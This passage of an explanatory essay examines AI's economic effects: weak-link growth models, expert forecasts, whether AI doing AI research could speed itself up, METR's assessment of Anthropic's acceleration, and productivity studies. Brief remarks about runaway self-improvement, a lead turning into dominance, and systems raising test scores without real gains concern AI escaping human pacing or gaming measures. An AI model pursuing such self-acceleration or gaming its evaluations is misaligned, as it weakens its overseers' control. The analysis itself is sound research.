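Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to cognitive work. They estimate that cognitive work makes up a third of all costs, because about two thirds of income goes to labour and they assume half of that pays for cognitive tasks. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to an economy where machines do nearly everything.

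| Share of costs that automation removes | Output at σ = 0.25 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | × 1.007 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | × 1.14 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| 90% | × 2.2 | × 10 | × 100^1.5 = 1,000 |
| 99% | × 4.6 | × 100 | × 1,000,000 |

At σ = 0.5, output doubles every time the share of the economy left to people halves. Automating the first half of the economy therefore doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99%. At 98%, output is already fifty times today's level, so the next percentage point adds fifty times what the whole economy produces now, while the first percentage point adds only 1% of today's output.

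The remaining share can keep halving forever, so the gain has no upper limit as s approaches 100%. At exactly 100% the formula gives infinite output, but factors it leaves out, such as energy or the number of machines, would limit actual output.

### Where the displaced workers go

These figures depend on the assumptions that the set of automated tasks doesn't grow and that free software or free thinking leads to no new inventions. The calculation also holds fixed the amount of work done on all the other tasks, so the people whose jobs disappear, such as the workshop's office staff, add nothing to output afterwards.

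They might instead join the manual workers. If they were just as good at the work, the manual stage would take half an hour, and an order would take an hour and a half instead of three hours. Output would double instead of rising by 50%. In their revised paper of March 2026, Jones and Tonetti explain that, in general, automation concentrates labour on fewer tasks and so puts more people on each remaining weak link.

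It is optimistic to assume that all displaced workers retrain, because an accountant can't become an electrician in a month, and more electricians need more vans and tools. But it is equally extreme to assume they produce nothing. The likely gain from free cognitive work at σ = 0.5 lies between the figures these two assumptions give, and even the lower figure is large by historical standards. Spread over ten years, a 50% gain adds about four percentage points a year to growth, and a doubling adds about seven.

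The assumption of infinite productivity, by contrast, overstates the gain, because real AI needs chips and electricity. But making a task ten times faster still achieves most of the possible gain. If the workshop's office stage took six minutes instead of an hour, the workshop would complete 43% more orders, compared with 50% if the stage took no time.

### How easily one task replaces another

The choice of σ matters more than any of this. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January and lowered it to 0.3 in March, which cuts the gain from free cognitive work to just under 19% (the paper rounds it down to 18%). They based the change on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. One review of that literature finds an average of 0.3, while individual studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that all these numbers are upper limits for σ, because firms that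 substitute machines for workers also change which tasks the machines do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that other models of AI and growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, and it treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as plausible for research tasks. At 0.67, free cognitive work would raise output by about 128%, roughly seven times the gain at 0.3. Economists who agree on what AI can do could therefore still give estimates of its effect on output that differ by a factor of seven.

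The history of computing favours a value below 1. Computer chips now have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If tasks substituted easily for one another, firms would have shifted their spending towards the tasks computers do well, and the share of income that pays for computers would have grown. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, because the price of computing fell faster than the amount bought increased.

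This is reasonable evidence that weak links exist, but it isn't precise enough to show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6. It also comes from an economy in which people did a large share of the work. If human help became very expensive, customers might find ways to do without it, such as by accepting a standard house that robots can assemble instead of a renovation that needs an electrician. Weak links would then limit output less than they do now.

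### When machines keep taking over tasks

The static formula describes a single jump. To see how growth might change over time, Jones and Tonetti first studied how automation raised productivity in the past. They found that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

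By this reasoning, AI that reached human level at human cost would have little immediate effect on output. Larger effects would depend on how quickly it then became cheaper or better. If the price of an AI task falls at least fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, those effects could follow soon.

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At σ = 0.3, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Better tractors would have done little for an economy whose clerks still added figures by hand. For AI, this suggests that becoming able to do new kinds of work is worth more than getting better at programming.

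The 87% depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in different years. For the whole business sector, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, machines' estimated yearly improvement would be only 0.1 percentage points faster than people's, instead of 3.6. The general argument about weak links would still hold, but it would lose most of its historical evidence.

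Their simulation of the future adds the loop in which higher output pays for more research, and machines gradually take over more tasks in both production and research. In the January version, output is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In the March version, which uses a lower σ, output is 13% above the old trend by 2060.

Growth accelerates slowly because the share of tasks left to people, falling by 2% a year, takes about 35 years to halve. Output also doesn't capture some of what people care about. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI might help researchers make faster progress against diseases such as cancer while overall growth looked modest.

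A second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, whereas the American economy grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. The acceleration would have to start later than it does in the simulation, so the simulated dates shouldn't be read as forecasts.

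### Invention aimed at the bottlenecks

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model would have looked familiar to an economist ten years ago and leaves out much of what optimists expect from AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but real inventors would have a strong reason to work on the bottlenecks. If machines did 90% of today's work for free, nearly all spending would go to the other 10%, and automating half of that 10% would double the economy's output at σ = 0.5.

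*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this idea some formal support. In its model, machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate, and firms put extra capital into tasks with little data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the extra capital partly makes up for the machines' uneven abilities, and automation eventually reaches every task.

But being expensive doesn't make a task easier to automate. Inventors have always had a reason to automate expensive work, and Jones and Tonetti assume that machines tend to take over tasks with high labour costs. Their rate of 2% a year therefore already reflects a good deal of invention aimed at expensive work. Coey's objection is strongest if AI makes inventors better at solving the problems they aim at, because data from before 2023 would then understate the future rate.

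Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, which the argument for a break describes as labour that firms can build. A digital worker that could learn any desk job would remove the cognitive weak links all at once, though it still couldn't do physical work such as rewiring a building. The simulation would then be misleading, because in it AI takes over tasks gradually.

A third objection is that the model leaves out work that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so a better machine never makes a person faster at the same task. But an electrician might finish sooner if an AI planned the wiring and found the fault. If AI did all the workshop's office work and also shortened the manual stage by 20%, output would rise by 67% instead of 50%. Many people already use AI as an assistant, so the model probably underestimates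 the gains from partial automation.

The blog Bayesian Investor goes further, predicting robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. At that point, the blogger argues, human bottlenecks would no longer matter much, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia at night and running a kindergarten class. The blogger thinks machines will soon be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

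He is right about the logic, but his date depends largely on assuming that AI's rapid progress in cognitive work will extend to physical work. METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete are weak evidence about when a robot could lift a patient safely. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about when capable robots will arrive, and economic theory can't settle that.

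### A difference in degree that can become one in kind

The weak-link model has no sudden break at human-level AI. If AI did all cognitive work but robots remained poor at physical work, output would rise once by a large amount, and growth would then depend on the physical tasks people still did. That would differ in degree from the effect of today's AI, although people living through a 50% gain within a decade would feel it as more than that. The static calculation leaves out research, so faster invention could make the gain larger.

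Growth changes in kind if the share of work left to people keeps shrinking towards zero. Jones and Tonetti compare three long-run cases. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they assume is 0.5% a year. If machines take over everything, output can grow without limit. In the third case, people always have some essential work, but its share of the economy keeps shrinking.

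The third case shows that the break doesn't require complete automation. If machines improve at the computer industry's pace, growth explodes even though people never stop working. If they improve at the slower pace of the whole business sector, growth rises towards 19% a year but takes a very long time to get there. So it matters less whether one human task survives than whether some fixed part of the economy always depends on human work.

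In the slower simulation, the three cases are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so in 2080 no one could tell from growth statistics whether machines would ever do the last 3% of tasks.

For a single occupation, the last task can matter much sooner. Jones argues that automating three quarters of a job may raise the pay of the people who do it, because the remaining work becomes the bottleneck, but that automating the whole job lowers their pay. He expects the first outcome for radiologists and the second for Uber drivers. Two occupations can therefore look equally exposed to AI for years before one abruptly loses its value.

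The same arithmetic limits how far economic growth alone could upset the balance of power. At σ = 0.5, a country that automated all its cognitive work first would be 50% richer, which isn't enough to dominate a rival that used to be its equal. A hundredfold advantage would be enough, but that requires machines to take over physical production as well.

### What forecasters expect

Models can show what follows from an assumption about σ or robots, but not how likely the assumption is. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

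Respondents first judged how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
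| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

They then forecast the American economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one came true. The economists' median answers show how much difference they expect rapid progress to make by 2050.

| Measure | 2025 | 2050, no condition | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
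| Yearly output growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in total factor productivity (five-year average) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Care and service jobs as a share of the labour force | 46% | 52.5% | 57.1% |

An ageing population would reduce the share of adults who work even without rapid progress in AI. Karger and colleagues compare the slow and rapid scenarios and attribute roughly half of the total fall in that share under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists expect the richest 10% of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050 if progress is rapid, up from 71.2% in 2023. The growing share of care and service jobs fits the weak-link model, since displaced workers might move to these tasks.

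A growth rate of 3.5% is far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's simulation, although the rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues calculate that this rate would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the unconditional forecast. Weak links alone don't easily explain such a small difference. Even at σ = 0.3, the static formula gives a gain of 25% once automation removes about two fifths of costs, and the rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at most tasks twenty years before 2050.

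In their written reasons, the economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and they compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also expected trade wars, climate change, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips to hold back growth. Their forecasts therefore combine the weak-link argument with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion. If AI could speed up adoption, growth would be faster than the forecasts and the historical comparisons behind them imply.

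The forecasts behind these medians are also very uncertain. The typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7% for growth around 2050 under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts for employment and found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work, a share far below any in the modern American record.

### Disagreement about effects

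Karger and colleagues find that most of the variation in the experts' long-run forecasts comes from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Cunningham had earlier argued the opposite, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become.

An economist with median views who became certain of rapid AI progress would raise their growth forecast for 2050 by one percentage point. But when both groups assume rapid progress, the median forecast is 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts, a gap of 1.8 points. Forecasts differ even more within each group. So even if everyone agreed that AI will soon surpass people at most tasks, much of the disagreement about growth would remain.

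The sample is a reason for some caution. Of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted, only 147 completed the survey, and 121 of those met their criteria. The economists who took part were younger than those who didn't and had fewer publications in leading journals. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which changed the main findings little, but this can't correct for any differences in opinion between economists who would spend eight hours on such a survey and those who wouldn't.

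A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, while the finding about disagreement concerns the long run. Two people can accept the same scenario for 2030 and still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2050. In the survey, this would appear as disagreement about economic effects, although it is partly about capabilities. Economists and AI experts who assume rapid progress differ by only 0.4 points in their growth forecasts up to 2030. The gap of 1.8 points by 2050 may reflect different views of how an economy adopts powerful AI, or of how much further AI will improve after it has surpassed people at most tasks.

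## Whether AI that does AI research would speed itself up

AI research is a single occupation done mostly on computers, so a system might do it well and still be unable to run a hospital ward or learn a trade from a dozen examples. But if it found better ways to train AI, its successors might find better ones still, and a company could go from such a system to human-level AI in months instead of decades. Even if today's systems differ from human-level AI only in degree, the gap could close so fast that everyone else would experience a sudden break. Progress that fast could also turn a six-month lead over rivals into the dominance Bostrom described.

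AI speeding up its own development is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term people use in several senses. In a note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some people mean any help AI gives to AI research, which already happens. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, which doesn't exist yet. Whether this would be a break from today's machine learning depends on whether progress would keep getting faster without more people or chips.

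### Doublings that get shorter or longer

Whether AI that does AI research would speed itself up depends on how many times AI efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. This number is called the return to research. Efficiency here means how much AI work a company gets from each chip.

Suppose a company has handed all its research to AI and has a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. With a return of 2, it takes 1.4 times as much work, and twice as many researchers finish it in about 70% of the time. With a return of ½, it takes four times as much work, and twice as many researchers need twice as long.

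| Doubling of efficiency | Return of 2 | Return of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |

The times in the middle column add up to less than three and a half years, however many doublings there are, so efficiency would become infinite within that time if nothing else limited it. With a return of exactly 1, efficiency would double every year.

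The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it need not, because progress could slow down even if AI did all the research and every generation improved on the last.

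### When chips run short

The example leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

Suppose each project takes a month of thinking and a month of experiments, and the company can't get more chips. AI that thinks instantly would halve the length of a project, so research effort would double once and then stop growing. With a return of 2, efficiency would at first improve twice as fast as before, but each doubling would still make the next one 1.4 times as hard. After two doublings, the company would be back at its old pace and would keep slowing down.

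The limit would loosen if better methods also reduced the computing power that experiments need, and tighten if ideas had to be tested on ever larger models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their later paper with Cunningham, they call these findings inconclusive. It may also take time to bring more chips into use. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

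### Why Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is too weak

Companies have automated only part of their research, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: the return to research, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if the company adds no people or chips.

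They measure efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips devoted to research, so the return on research effort is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Their estimate implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

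The second number is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, below the 1 it needs.

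Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate. The gain also applies only to people, who are one input to research among several. If staff made up a third of the inputs, as one estimate of training costs suggests, and the inputs combined like labour and capital in the growth formula, total research effort would have risen by only 59%, or 3% per point.

Other estimates suggest a stronger loop. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only the first stage of training. The same paper cites an estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year for all stages. With that figure, the return to research is about 2, and the threshold for a self-sustaining loop falls to 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. So the finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining could be wrong even on the paper's own evidence. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues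 think the effect has been growing. In their note, Whitfill and Cunningham say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much of the research AI does

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, which means it did large pieces under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

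The share of the work that Claude does also differs from the resulting gain in speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 35% faster. The volume of code, by contrast, overstates the gain. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean they made eight times as many discoveries.

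Judgement about what to try next may matter more than either. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents. This shows that OpenAI finds the agents worth the computing they use, but it doesn't measure what they have discovered. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI hopes to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

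### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

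METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's central estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

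The result depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists alternatives ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

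METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. It is confident that Anthropic was not simply increasing the computing power it used for training faster than before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a big discovery might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too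 much".

Anthropic has nevertheless changed its position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 2 November warned that the company might soon cross it, and the version of 10 November treated it as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on a report by Gizmodo. Because an expected doubling also meets the threshold, the filing doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

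### Twice as fast, or faster and faster

The pace of progress can double without a runaway loop. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5. Each step of progress from new people and chips then leads to another half step through AI's help with research, then a quarter step, and so on, for a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Progress eventually settles at twice its old pace, as long as the company keeps adding people and chips at the old rate. The strength estimated above, 0.56, gives 2.3 times the old pace. METR's finding therefore fits well with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is strong but below the threshold.

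Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, which would require a feedback loop stronger than 1.

The best public evidence that the loop might be approaching 1 comes from Anthropic's staff. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these reports are accurate, the loop would be above 1 provided the new model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But people judge their own productivity poorly. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic survey was of little use for judging risk, partly because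 of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

METR also saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot examine it. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI made a start in November by publishing how well its models have learned to predict text over time. We will probably learn more from whether Anthropic's pace stays near double or keeps rising over the next year than from another survey.

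### Progress in some abilities but not others

Even a loop above 1 might accelerate progress only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. AI might cut the cost of that process to $25 million, then $12 million, and eventually almost nothing. The total would never fall below $50 million, so overall efficiency could at most double. Some processes also have a limit. For example, software that already uses half a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip.

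AI might also get better only at work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect programming, mathematics and games to accelerate before most other abilities, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks. AI could improve in this way and still be as bad as before at learning a new job. To produce a break from today's machine learning, this progress would have to lead to broader abilities, perhaps because an AI doing research discovered how to make models learn from a few examples and update their weights while in use. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible, but it is hard to predict, since a system that searches for higher test scores may find many ways to raise them without making that discovery.

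If AI progress sped up only in some areas, the tasks AI still did poorly would limit the economic gains. But success at hacking is easy to check, so AI could improve at it fast enough to upset the balance of power.

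## What today's systems have changed in the economy

Anthropic's engineers report that Claude makes them several times as productive, but they work for the company that develops it. Elsewhere, researchers have found large gains on many individual tasks, smaller gains in most firms and little effect in national statistics. Economists disagree about whether the gains shrink because firms haven't yet reorganised around AI or because today's systems can do too little of most people's work.

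### Controlled trials of single tasks

In a controlled trial, researchers decide at random who may use AI, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. The Economist cited two such trials in an article that the Indian newspaper Mint republished in February 2026. In one, ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by nearly 40%, and in the other, consultants became 12 to 25% more productive. A review of studies in real workplaces found average gains of 15 to 30%.

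In METR's early 2025 trial, by contrast, programming tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers still believed AI had saved them time, and on average they misjudged its effect by 40 percentage points.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

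METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If she keeps those five out of the trial, METR will measure no gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

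The true gain is therefore probably larger than the trial found, but nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the blogger TFD, estimates a 12% gain on tasks that developers had expected AI to speed up substantially, compared with 6% overall.

### From faster tasks to more valuable work

If a programmer spends a third of her time writing code and the rest on planning, meetings and testing, doubling her coding speed saves a sixth of her time and lets her finish 20% more projects. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note from the US Federal Reserve, gives such bottlenecks in the rest of the work as one possible reason why gains in experiments don't show up in national figures.

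AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of researchers who use it to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but it isn't very important to the project, so the researchers have gained more speed than value. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

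Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know how badly people judged their speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks in which they had no expertise. AI helped all of them equally with ideas, but when they had to carry out the work, those whose skills were furthest from the task did 13% worse than specialists. This suggests that AI can't fully replace a specialist, because its user still needs to know the field.

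### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the code.

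The developers who adopted AI first were already far more productive than the others, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They then subtracted the change in output among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same, to remove the effect of anything that influenced everyone in those months.

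Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. Under the strictest controls, the gain was 50% at the amount of use developers had reached. Output took about nine months of use to double, and the company as a whole came close to its target in April 2026, the tenth month. The researchers could not separate the effects of the three generations of models released in that period, so practice may have mattered as much as better AI.

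Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain that let the developers reach the target. Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the rest, because the average code change became larger. But AI sometimes writes longer code for the same result, so a larger change is not always more useful.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many changes and increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. Catalini and colleagues worry about this imbalance, in which work becomes cheaper to produce but not to check. So far it seems to have done little harm here, since developers did not reverse or repair a larger share of the changes.

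AI helped much more with code started since 2022 than with older code, where it brought hardly any gain. This may help explain why METR's first group of programmers, who worked on mature projects, became slower. The company also set no limit on AI spending, and He and colleagues regard the company's gain as an upper bound, not an industry average.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI has led to far more code but few additional releases of finished software. O'Reilly reports that attempts to assemble and test new code succeed only 70.8% of the time, the lowest rate in five years.

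### What executives report

Software companies are unusually well placed to use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives from many kinds of business in four countries. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But Mint reports that executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week, and nine out of ten saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity.

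American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) were more positive. They reported gains and expected larger ones, although measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. According to Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*, a Czech summary of the research, gains in finance and highly skilled services exceeded 2%. Most of the gains came from better products and from reaching customers more effectively, not from cutting costs.

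The two surveys may be compatible. A minority of firms with large gains can produce a positive average even if most firms gain nothing, and an executive may think AI helps without being able to measure the benefit.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University studied employment in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming. According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Federal Reserve staff paper, their main result was that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by 16% after language models appeared, relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in occupations less exposed to AI.

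Comparing young workers with older colleagues helps rule out causes that should affect both, such as a fall in demand for software. But according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, the fall in young workers' employment could equally reflect cost-cutting by technology companies that had hired too many people in earlier years. Such companies usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people most. Economists find that the decline in exposed occupations comes mainly from slower hiring, not layoffs, but both AI and earlier overhiring would produce this pattern.

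Figures from Sweden are just as ambiguous. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* reports that the share of newly qualified programmers from vocational colleges who found work fell from 90% to 69% in three years. If AI caused the fall, firms may suffer too. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta argue that firms that automate junior tasks may later lack experienced staff, because people learn a profession by doing those tasks.

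*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes AI's effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. The occupations that AI affects most employ a limited share of Americans. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, firms reported retraining staff because of AI more often than laying them off.

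### How much time Americans spend using AI

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that a Census Bureau survey found about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while other surveys put the share between 58% and 78%. The results depend on how the question is worded, which firms take part, and how the survey weights them. Large firms use AI more, so a survey that counts every firm equally will find less adoption than one that weights firms by number of employees.

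How much people use AI matters more than whether they have tried it. 金融界 reports that more than 40% of American workers use it at work, but only about 10% do so every day. The Economist cited an estimate that the share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If people are 15 to 30% more productive in those hours, the increase of 1.6 percentage points adds

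1.6% × 15% = 0.24% to 1.6% × 30% = 0.48%

to output per hour. This agrees with the magazine's own estimate that AI had added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year. The Economist considers its estimate almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that people put all the time they save to productive use.

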